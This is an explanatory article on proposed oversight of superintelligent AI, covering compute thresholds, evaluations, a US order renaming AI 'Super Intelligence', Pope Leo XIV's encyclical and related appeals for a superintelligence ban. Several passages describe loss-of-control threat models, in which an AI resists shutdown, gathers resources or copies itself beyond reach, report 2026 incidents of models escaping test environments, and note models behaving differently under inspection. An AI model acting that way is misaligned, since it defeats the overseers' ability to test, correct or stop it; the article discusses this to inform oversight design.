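# Institutional oversight mechanisms proposed for superintelligent AI systems

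## What superintelligence and institutional oversight mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from mathematics and programming to strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody has built one, but several companies say they aim to. Governments, researchers and religious bodies, including the Holy See, have proposed institutions to oversee what those companies build. The proposals range from a committee of a company's own board to an international agency with inspectors.

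An oversight mechanism assigns a named body to check AI developers or their systems, with stated powers and consequences. Oversight is independent when the developer does not control that body and cannot dismiss it at will. A company's internal safety team may do honest and useful work and still not be independent, because the chief executive can disband it.

### How superintelligence differs from today's models

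In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. It is the main reason some of them expect AI to move quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

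Companies today sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. "Frontier" is a relative term, so the leading model of 2023 is unremarkable now, whereas superintelligence is defined against a fixed standard, human ability. Frontier models already beat specialists at some tasks but do poorly on others that a competent office worker can handle, so it is hard to place them at a single point on a scale leading up to superintelligence. Most writers place artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as good as people at most intellectual work, somewhere on that scale, but they disagree about how good it must be and at how much of that work.

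A regulator who waited for a system to meet the definition of superintelligence, by outperforming everyone at nearly everything, would begin oversight too late. Proposals therefore rely on proxies that can be measured earlier, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or its score on a test of dangerous skills. Any proxy can miss a dangerous system or flag a harmless one.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official American name

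The vocabulary gained a second problem on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The order does not change any statute, impose duties on private parties or carry a penalty.

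For now, the executive order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which does not single out especially powerful systems. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, summarised that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This includes spam filters and the software banks use to score loan applications.

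The name "Super Intelligence" already had another meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called it "an existing term of art", and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. The two meanings could easily be confused. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which Roll Call, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), described as aimed at one type of AI. Under the government's new definition, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would also cover spam filters. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, saw the practical difficulty as managing two vocabularies that cover the same systems in some settings and perhaps not in others. The summary above her article spells the new official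 term as one word, "superintelligence".

Officials have publicly adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI". On 13 November, with all flights in the United States grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about a possible AI error. Mullin corrected the term to "SI" before answering, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, will make the term mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

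The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president draft legislative language defining Super Intelligence. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the existing one for AI. No draft appears to have become public by the start of December. Kratsios may have missed the deadline, or the White House may have kept the draft private. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order leaves open whether the draft will be published. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. Until it does, the capitalized "Super Intelligence" means AI in general, while "superintelligence" as one word means the hypothetical system.

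### Compute, evaluations, audits and alignment

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text or other data in small pieces called tokens, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and nudges the parameters to make the error smaller. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

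training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and another four to work out and apply the correction. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, training on 20,000 chips takes about five weeks.

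A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the model in the example, but one of 10²⁶ would not. Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because the large number of chips required is hard to hide. But compute does not directly measure ability. Better training methods produce the same skill with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

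An evaluation tests the model itself, either for what it can do, such as breaking into a protected computer network, or for what it tends to do, such as deceiving its user when that helps it finish a task. Success shows that the model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or stopped too soon, and a capable model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

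In an external audit, an outside organisation examines whether a developer's safety controls exist and work, for example whether staff actually monitor the model during training and whether anyone fixes the faults they find. Frontier developers currently do much of their own testing, so each company is the main assessor of its own product (Business Standard, 2026). The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed on the day of the renaming order provides for outside auditors or evaluators, but it does not name a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass "independent audits" that checked quite different things.

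Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This could happen suddenly, if a system copied itself to machines its developer could not reach. It could also happen gradually, if hospitals, markets and armies came to depend on AI systems that people would not risk switching off.

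### Questions to ask of an oversight mechanism

Oversight proposals often use the same words, such as "independent", "rigorous" and "accountable", but differ widely in what they would require anyone to do. Five questions bring out the differences.

- Who oversees? It matters who appoints the body, who pays it and who can dismiss it, as well as whether it has staff who understand the systems.
- What triggers the check? The trigger may be a compute threshold, a test result, an accident or an activity. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
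- At what stage does it come: before training, before release, or while the model is in use?
- With what access? An evaluator may get the public version of a model, or a version with its safeguards switched off, or the company's internal records and staff as well.
- With what penalty? The answer runs from nothing, through publicity and fines, to a power to stop the model. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, Lau and colleagues report.

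Suppose a country passes a one-sentence law requiring any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to have an outside body test it before release. The 200-billion-parameter model falls under this law. Because the law does not specify who chooses the evaluator, the developer hires the one with a reputation for being the most lenient. The evaluator gets ten days with the public version, with safeguards on, and finds that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack. It never learns whether the model could carry one out if someone bypassed its refusals. Meanwhile, the company has used the model internally for four months, which the law allows because internal use is not release. Even if the evaluator had found something alarming, the company could still have released the model the next day, because the law requires only that the model be tested, not that it pass.

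Each gap has a remedy with its own drawback. A government could assign the evaluator, but it might not find enough qualified ones. It could demand deeper access for evaluators, but this would expose valuable secrets to more people. It could move the check to the start of training, but the evaluator would then have only plans to review. A power to block release would make the test's result enforceable, but a false alarm could then delay a safe model.

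In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order provides for oversight from outside the company and specifies when access begins and how long it lasts. But the regime is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring stressed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so in practice oversight begins only if the developer decides to take part. Arnold & Porter warned that companies that publicly commit themselves and then fail to comply may still face claims of deceptive practice or, if their shares trade publicly, of misleading investors.

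### Loss of control and concentration of power

Most of the proposals respond to two worries, one of which is loss of control. The argument is roughly that developers train a model until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims line by line, so its aims may differ from the intended ones in ways that testing does not reveal. On this argument, a system with almost any long-range aim has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, and one that is much better than its overseers at planning and hacking might succeed. Critics dispute the middle steps. They argue that training may well produce systems that plan skilfully within a task but have no aims beyond it, and that even a brilliant planner needs chips, electricity and human cooperation. The incidents of 2026, in which models under test escaped isolated environments and reached outside computer systems, support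 the premise that developers cannot always predict what their models will do, but they are much weaker evidence about what aims a superintelligence would have.

The worry about concentration of power applies even if a superintelligent system isn't misaligned, because it concerns whom the system obeys. Every government and company today depends on large numbers of people who can refuse orders, such as engineers, officials and soldiers. An owner of obedient superintelligence could do without them, and could use an early lead to keep rivals from catching up. The belief that the winner would gain such power also encourages a race. Business Standard quoted Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins," and a government that believes this has little patience for long safety tests.

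The remedies for these two dangers can conflict. Putting all the most advanced work into a single supervised laboratory would leave fewer places where control could fail, but would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Leaving the work spread among many developers would do the reverse. New international institutions of either kind also face an objection. According to Wiley, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating international structures that could constrain innovation.

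### Whether and when superintelligence will arrive

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because most forecasters predict when AI will reach some milestone short of superintelligence, and they choose different milestones.

People who expect superintelligence soon point to the speed of recent progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace held, the length would slightly more than triple each year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its forecasts partly on these measurements. Many who expect superintelligence soon also think that AI systems will take over more and more of AI research, which would start the loop Good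 described.

A forecast date for AGI depends on how the forecaster defines AGI, and often on a condition. A forecaster who requires a system only to match an average office worker will name an earlier year than one who requires it to beat the best professionals in every field. Another forecaster might give 2050 as the median date on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, and put the chance of that at 80 per cent. This forecaster gives AGI only a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of arriving by 2050.

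Much of the remaining dispute is about what the trend in task length measures. Test tasks come with clear instructions and a way to mark the answer, while much professional work has neither. It is also uncertain whether AI systems that do research would keep speeding up their own improvement or would soon be limited by chip supply and slow experiments. The timing of superintelligence matters a great deal for the design of oversight. If it is only a few years away, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late, and oversight would depend on checks that governments and companies can set up within months. If it is decades away, there is time to build an international agency, but any compute threshold written in 2026 could be badly out of date by then.

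## The Holy See: independent oversight with a part for communities

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has no power over any AI company, but it has made the oversight of AI part of its official teaching. The main document is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical on protecting the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches on faith or morals, now usually addressed to all Catholics and often to the wider public. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it ten days later.

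An encyclical ranks among the weightiest forms of a pope's ordinary teaching. Catholics owe its moral principles serious assent, though they may disagree about how to apply them to practical questions, such as how quickly hospitals should adopt AI. No state or company has to obey it, so its influence comes through persuasion and can take decades. Catholic trade unions and political parties were still drawing on *Rerum Novarum*, an 1891 letter about labour and capital, long after it was published. Two Vatican departments had already published a joint note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, in 2025. That note invoked subsidiarity too, but according to Catholic Outlook's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical gives the subject the full weight of Catholic social teaching.

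### Private power over systems nobody fully understands

Leo XIV writes in paragraph 5 that states once did the most to steer new technology, whereas today the main drivers are private companies, often with more resources than many governments. In paragraph 95 he adds that a few such companies control platforms, data and computing power, and that power concentrated in this way tends to become opaque and escape public oversight.

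The systems are also opaque. In paragraph 98, Leo describes current AI as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up a framework in which the system grows rather than designing every detail. This is a fair lay description of training. Companies therefore depend on systems they cannot fully explain, and the public depends on those companies without being able to inspect them.

Leo argues in paragraphs 102 to 104 that AI is never morally neutral, because every system embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. A system that sorts people for jobs, loans or public services can treat some of them as less worthy while looking objective, which makes its decisions hard to contest. Anyone checking such a system therefore has to examine its design and data as well as its owner's intended purpose.

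### Traceable responsibility, law and a slower pace

In paragraph 105 Leo XIV asks for clear responsibility at every stage, from the design of an AI system to the moment somebody relies on its result. People must be able to find out who has to justify a decision and monitor it, to challenge it when necessary, and to have the harm repaired. Suppose a city uses an AI system to rank applicants for public housing, and the system wrongly puts one family at the bottom. The clerk followed the ranking, the city bought the software in good faith, and the developer cannot explain the score, so each can blame someone else. For the family, clear responsibility would probably mean an official who has to give reasons, a developer with records good enough for an investigation, and a route of appeal.

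Leo XIV (2026) returned to the point in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address on 30 October to AI researchers visiting the Vatican. He warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personality, which he feared would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope, spelled out the commercial worry that a company could answer a grieving family by blaming its model. Legal personality need not have this effect, since the law treats companies as persons and can still hold their directors liable in some cases. But a model has no money to pay compensation unless somebody is made to provide it, so the burden of proof seems to fall on those who want to give AI systems legal personality.

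In paragraph 106 of the encyclical, Leo XIV argues that technology is growing faster than the norms, safeguards and institutions that could govern it, and that ethics in the abstract will not close the gap. He asks for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does its job. Without these, he expects the people who control data and computing power to write the rules.

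He also defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times. Hospitals and ministries adopt systems that already exist, but a superintelligence could become dangerous inside the laboratory that trains it, months before anyone outside adopts it. In the next paragraph, Leo asks for political involvement that can slow things down generally, and a reader could extend this to training. He doesn't say so himself in these paragraphs, and he gives no level of ability or risk at which a developer should stop.

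### Why alignment is not enough

Many AI researchers regard alignment as the central safety problem. In paragraph 107, Leo XIV accepts alignment as a goal but says it is not enough. If a handful of people decide which values a system should follow, their moral vision becomes what he calls the "invisible infrastructure" of everything built on that system. He therefore adds the condition that people outside the company must be able to discuss the ethical framework openly and hold it to shared standards of social justice.

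This is another form of the worry about concentrated power. If millions of people take advice on medicine, politics or how to raise their children from a model that follows its developer's instructions perfectly, the developer gains an influence over them that no voter approved. The developer's engineers would consider that model a success, and better engineering would only make the influence more reliable.

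This condition is hard to meet. People in the same country disagree about abortion and free speech, and agreement across the world is harder still, so the "shared standards" may cover very little, or may be the standards of whoever runs the discussion. Leo offers no procedure for settling this. Publishing a system's instructions would be a modest start, because outsiders could then read and criticise them. But if a developer cannot reliably give a system any aims at all, open debate about the right aims won't fix that, so a regulator worried about loss of control would need to check the engineering whatever the public decided about values.

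### Oversight by communities

The most distinctive part of the Catholic proposal is subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well. Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), where he called it unjust for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do for itself. The larger body's role is to help the smaller ones and to act where they cannot.

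Leo XIV applies the principle of subsidiarity to AI in paragraphs 108 and 109. He argues that communities and intermediary organisations (bodies between the individual and the state, such as unions and professional associations) should contribute to oversight and not simply receive decisions made elsewhere. He says subsidiarity also requires protecting their ability to make choices and corrections, and he objects to confining them to oversight after someone else has set the standards. He wants data, which many people help to produce, to be managed at least partly as a shared good.

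The encyclical illustrates the idea early on with a biblical comparison. The builders of Babel had one language, one technology and one direction, and their project fell apart. Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section. His example fits poorly with proposals to gather all advanced AI work in one supervised laboratory.

The principle is fairly easy to apply at a hospital. Nurses and patients' groups could help decide whether to use an AI system that sorts emergency cases, what it must never do, and when the hospital should withdraw it, because they know things about the ward that the developer does not. It is much harder to see what a nurses' union could contribute to deciding whether a laboratory in another country should start training a more powerful model. The evidence is technical, much of it is secret, and the decision may have to be made quickly.

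Subsidiarity assigns a decision to the lowest level *able* to make it well, which for that question may be a national regulator or an international body rather than the union. Similarly, John XXIII argued in *Pacem in Terris* (1963) that some problems need a worldwide public authority and that subsidiarity should govern its relations with states. For superintelligence, the principle would therefore tend to give communities a strong say over where AI is used and give a central body control over the most dangerous training, with communities represented when that body sets its standards. Leo does not draw this line himself, and people could disagree for years about where it belongs.

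Participation can also become a formality. In paragraph 87, which concerns the Church's own affairs, Leo asks for participatory bodies that are genuine and not merely nominal. By that standard, a company's public consultation would be merely nominal if it took place after the company had fixed a release date.

### What it means to "disarm" AI

Presenting the encyclical on 25 May, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He came to this view through talks with people in the industry, including some "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026).

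In paragraph 110, Leo XIV defines disarming AI as freeing it from a mentality of armed competition, which he also finds in business and in the race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets. He wants to discredit the assumption that technical power confers a right to govern, and to break monopolistic control. He says he is not rejecting technology. He also thinks regulation alone is not enough, because AI is already an environment people live in as well as a force they have to deal with.

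Leo XIV's criteria for weapons are more exact. He demanded that the chain of command behind any strike using AI always be known, according to an AP report that PBS published as *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. In the October address he cited paragraphs 198 to 200 of the encyclical for the rule that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. Each adjective adds a requirement. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a list he has no time to read is formally in control but hardly informed. Leo urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. His predecessor, Francis, told the leaders of the G7 in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

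Disarmament is difficult because somebody has to go first. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, said in June that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", as Letters from Leo reported. That is an insult, but a related objection is serious: if a pope's appeal slows American companies but not Chinese ones, the race continues with a different leader. Leo's best answer is in paragraph 218, where he describes a "healthy realism" that starts from interests, fears and constraints and relies on credible institutions and verifiable guarantees. Disarmament on those terms is mutual, and each side can check the other. He leaves others to work out how to do the checking, which is an engineering and diplomatic question.

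### From Francis's treaty to Leo's missing institutions

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis had already urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty regulating the development and use of AI. He thought states should regulate AI at home, while international organisations could help them reach agreements and coordinate enforcement. A treaty on development could apply to a model before its release, but Francis did not propose limits or inspectors.

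The Holy See could join such a treaty because it is a subject of international law in its own right. It was a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency and ratified the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, which shows how little a ban achieves without the countries that have the technology.

Leo XIV is less definite about the legal form. In paragraph 225 he asks diplomats to negotiate shared regulations on the use of digital technologies, mainly to protect civilians from cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns. In paragraph 226 he calls international organisations, "particularly the United Nations", essential instruments of peace, and says their present weakness shows the need for profound reforms. The United Nations is the only existing international organisation he names in his passages on AI governance and on diplomacy, and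 he gives it no specific task in overseeing AI companies.

The Pope's public remarks in September were general. He told a Rome conference that innovation should serve human dignity and the common good, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*. On 28 September he said that concerns about AI "should be taken seriously" but that he was not in "panic mode", according to CNA's *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'* (2026).

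In the October address, Leo XIV went further on institutions. He told the researchers that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that perhaps the most urgent challenge is to create institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. He said this requires "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability" (as translated in AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*), so that people can examine and challenge decisions about developing and using AI and obtain remedies for harm. The United States government disagrees with the Holy See on this point. The president's science adviser had taken the opposite position at the Security Council five weeks earlier.

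The five questions from the previous section show how much remains for someone else to design.

- Who oversees? A body independent of the developers, with communities taking part. Leo does not say who would appoint it, pay for it or be able to dismiss its members.
- What triggers a check? He names sensitive areas such as employment, credit, public services and the use of force, but no compute threshold or test result.
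- At what stage? Responsibility starts with design. He sets no date or milestone for an outside examination.
- With what access? He wants the ethical frameworks open to discussion and decisions open to examination. Whether inspectors could see a company's records, or test a model with its safeguards off, he leaves open.
- With what penalty? Those harmed should receive remedies. Fines, and any power to halt training, are for lawmakers to settle.

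Some of this is deliberate. At the launch in May, Leo said the Church does "not possess technical answers" and does not want to displace experts, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). A commentator in the National Catholic Reporter also read him as making a basic claim about accountability rather than proposing a detailed regulatory framework.

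The Vatican has an AI commission, which Leo created in May 2026, but its job is to coordinate the Vatican's own offices, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, which cites the Holy See's press office. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who chairs the commission, said at the October meeting that he wanted to move from words and ideas to policies and actions, and asked, "Who should do what?", according to Vatican News' Spanish-language *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*. Participants in other Vatican gatherings have given more specific answers, including in a 2025 appeal, but in their own names. On 2 December, Leo was still describing a goal and not yet an institution when he encouraged Nobel peace laureates to keep working so that AI might become "an instrument of peace", according to Catholic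 Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*.

### Does the argument reach a system outside human control?

In paragraph 99, Leo XIV holds that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence but do not understand what they produce. They have no experiences and no conscience, so they cannot bear responsibility. He therefore argues that the people who design, sell and rely on these systems must answer for their effects. A few of those people hold great power with little outside scrutiny, so he argues that they should be subject to independent oversight.

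Computer scientists and philosophers dispute the claim about understanding. Some think that a system which explains a proof and corrects its own mistakes understands the proof in every sense that matters, while others see only elaborate imitation. Leo's case for oversight holds either way, because a company with dangerous technology and no outside scrutiny needs checking even if its product understands nothing. His argument against giving machines rights would weaken if they turned out to have experiences.

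Leo's argument covers much of the harder case, a system that nobody controls. A computer virus understands nothing and can still shut down a hospital, so calling AI a tool does not imply that it is safe. People are also responsible for what they did before control was lost. A dam owner who ignores cracks is responsible for the flood, even though he cannot stop the water. Likewise, a company that trained a system it could not reliably stop would be responsible for having trained it. The October address supports this reading, since Leo said in it that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control.

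But much of what he means by accountability happens after the event. People identify who was responsible, challenge the decision and repair the damage, which assumes they are still able to. In the 2026 incidents, when models under test broke out of isolated environments, knowing which company was responsible did not by itself stop anything. An appeal procedure would be useless against a superintelligence that people could no longer correct. Oversight for that case has to come before training or release, and the overseer needs the power to block either. The "rigorous evaluation" in paragraph 106 could become such a check, but it would need thresholds and a veto.

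Calling AI a tool could also mislead a careless regulator. A model might behave differently when it is being inspected, and an evaluator who assumes that it does only what its user directs won't test for deception. Leo avoids this mistake by stressing how little even developers know about what happens inside their systems. By the end of October, he had certainly heard a stronger warning. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who took part in the Vatican meeting, said that leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit a high chance that success would kill everyone, 24 Chasa reported. Leo did not adopt that forecast in his address, and his case for oversight does not depend on it.

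### Acemoglu's objection

The economist Daron Acemoglu welcomes the encyclical, but in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (Acemoglu, 2026) he argues that Leo never properly challenges the industry's aim of building systems that mimic people and can do everything a person does. Acemoglu considers this aim a design mistake because human and machine intelligence have different strengths. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error in the world, while AI systems find patterns in enormous amounts of data. He would rather have AI that helps an electrician diagnose a fault or a nurse interpret symptoms. He also rejects the usual reply that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. He argues that four decades of digital automation have concentrated income at the top and reduced middle-skill work, with disappointing growth in productivity.

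A defender of Leo could reply that subsidiarity explains his restraint. If decisions belong with the people able to make them well, a pope should state the principles and let parliaments, regulators, unions and firms design technology policy. A detailed papal plan for the AI industry would fit poorly with his argument that a few powerful people should not decide for everyone.

That answers part of the objection by explaining why the encyclical contains no draft statute. But Acemoglu's complaint is about purpose, which Leo considers within his remit. In October he asked the researchers what AI should be for, and in paragraph 109 of the encyclical he insists that social justice must shape the design of AI systems from the outset. He could have said that replacing workers is usually the wrong aim without telling engineers how to build anything. Acemoglu concedes that Leo comes close in a passage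 regretting that workers so often have to adapt to machines.

The disagreement matters for oversight of superintelligence because an independent body checks what its mandate requires. An inspector responsible only for safety might approve a system that could do every job in the economy, provided it stayed under control. In Acemoglu's view, the mistake is deciding to build such a system, which happens before any inspection. The communities in Leo's scheme could raise that objection, but only if they have a say in setting the standards.

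## Appeals from Vatican gatherings and other faiths: a treaty, red lines and an enforcement body

In September 2025, eight months before the encyclical, experts meeting in the Vatican asked for a binding treaty and a body able to enforce it, both of which Leo XIV has so far left open. Their appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, came out of the third World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which St Peter's Basilica organised with three partner organisations.

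*Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)*, a piece by one of the drafters in the newsletter LeggeZero (2025), describes how the text was written. Fifteen people met in the offices that look after the basilica and argued over the text line by line, including the meaning of "superintelligence". They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, the Nigerian digital-rights activist Nnenna Nwakanma and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari took part online. The journalist Riccardo Luna coordinated the group, with the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti as scientific coordinator.

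None of them spoke for the Holy See. They call themselves "an independent roundtable" and address the appeal to the Pope, among others. Leo welcomed the wider fraternity meeting and praised its participants' "no" to war in an address published by the Vatican (2025), but welcoming a conference is not the same as endorsing a text that some of its guests wrote. Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, later mistakenly called the document "the Papal appeal".

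### Eleven principles and one sentence on enforcement

The appeal has eleven principles. Several are general, such as care for the environment and opposition to monopolies, but others would change what companies may do. Systems would have to be independently tested before release and throughout their use. AI could never have legal personality or make life-or-death decisions in war, policing, border control, health care or the courts. Building uncontrollable systems would be illegal. Nobody could develop superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and clear and broad public consent.

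The drafters devote part of one sentence to institutions, asking for a binding international treaty that sets red lines (uses or capabilities that an agreement forbids outright) and "an independent oversight institution with enforcement powers". They do not specify who would appoint its members or what it could do to a company that refused it entry. One drafter, writing in LeggeZero, imagines a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would inspect large laboratories and make sure none crossed certain risk thresholds. This is his own reading and does not appear in the text.

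An inspector would have trouble applying the description of superintelligence as "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence". Read broadly, it covers much of what frontier developers do now, since nobody can rule out that potential, but a narrow reading covers nothing until a system is nearly finished. The rule on life-and-death decisions would also be hard to apply in medicine. An implanted defibrillator already decides when to shock a patient's heart without asking a doctor, and a treaty would need an exception for a version that used AI to make that decision better.

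### Benanti's case against an artificial master

Benanti, who teaches moral philosophy at LUISS, a university in Rome, and has advised the Vatican on AI, set out his own argument in December 2025 in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. He holds that human intelligence includes wisdom, moral reasoning and an orientation toward truth and beauty, which he takes to be qualities of the soul. In his view, a program that processes data has none of these, however well it imitates them. Putting such a program in charge of people would create a "lifeless authority", so he argues that AI must remain a tool. He also considers it morally unacceptable to build systems that nobody can control. He therefore wants superintelligence held back until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public has clearly consented. Treaties and red lines, enforced by independent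 oversight, would hold developers to this.

A reader commented under the essay that even if people have souls and machines don't, nobody knows what souls *do*, so we can't infer any limits on a machine's abilities from the difference. Benanti doesn't claim that we can, and he plainly fears what these systems could become. But the objection shows that the second half of his essay depends little on the first, since an atheist who thinks a machine could be wise has the same reason to want evidence of control before a company builds one.

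The religious premise would matter more if scientists agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe. Someone worried only about loss of control might then let it run a country's economy, but Benanti would still object to making it a master. The premise also supports his refusal to give AI systems rights. Both his refusal and Leo's would be harder to defend if machines turned out to have experiences.

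Despite its title, the essay is not Church teaching. Wiaterek called it "an insider's view" in *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI* and noted that people working on AI safety were still waiting for an official document. Leo did not adopt Benanti's two conditions in the encyclical's passages on governing AI.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Those conditions had by then reached a much larger audience. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, the date given in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The single-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The statement has gathered more than 70,000 signatures.

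The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names three religious signatories: Benanti and the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Moore called smarter-than-human machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Kim was milder, objecting to a race without "clear and morally informed parameters".

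The first condition matches word for word the September appeal, which Tegmark helped write. The institute is also a donor to the publisher of Transformer, the outlet that ran Benanti's essay. Transformer disclosed this in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The appeal, the essay and the Statement therefore look more like one proposal from overlapping circles than conclusions three groups reached separately, though these ties don't make anyone insincere.

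Russell said when he signed that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. It is probably most like the rule for medicines, which a company may not sell until it has shown that they are safe enough, so the burden of proof moves to the developer. But a medicines regulator has a statute, a staff and rules for clinical trials, while the Statement has nobody to decide when its conditions are met. It is unclear whether there would be a broad consensus if four in five experts were satisfied and the fifth feared extinction. The experts would also have to judge a system that did not exist yet, using evidence from weaker ones that might behave differently.

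Public buy-in is no easier to measure. It could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the signatories do not say whether Americans could consent on behalf of everyone else. The institute's own poll found that 64 per cent of Americans want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5 per cent support the present unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the 5 per cent figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because some of the remaining 95 per cent may have no opinion and others may want both regulation and an American victory in the race.

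In the institute's defence, its stated aim is to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush, and a single sentence that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice would sign serves that aim rather well. The institute does not present the Statement as a draft law.

### Which other religious bodies name a mechanism?

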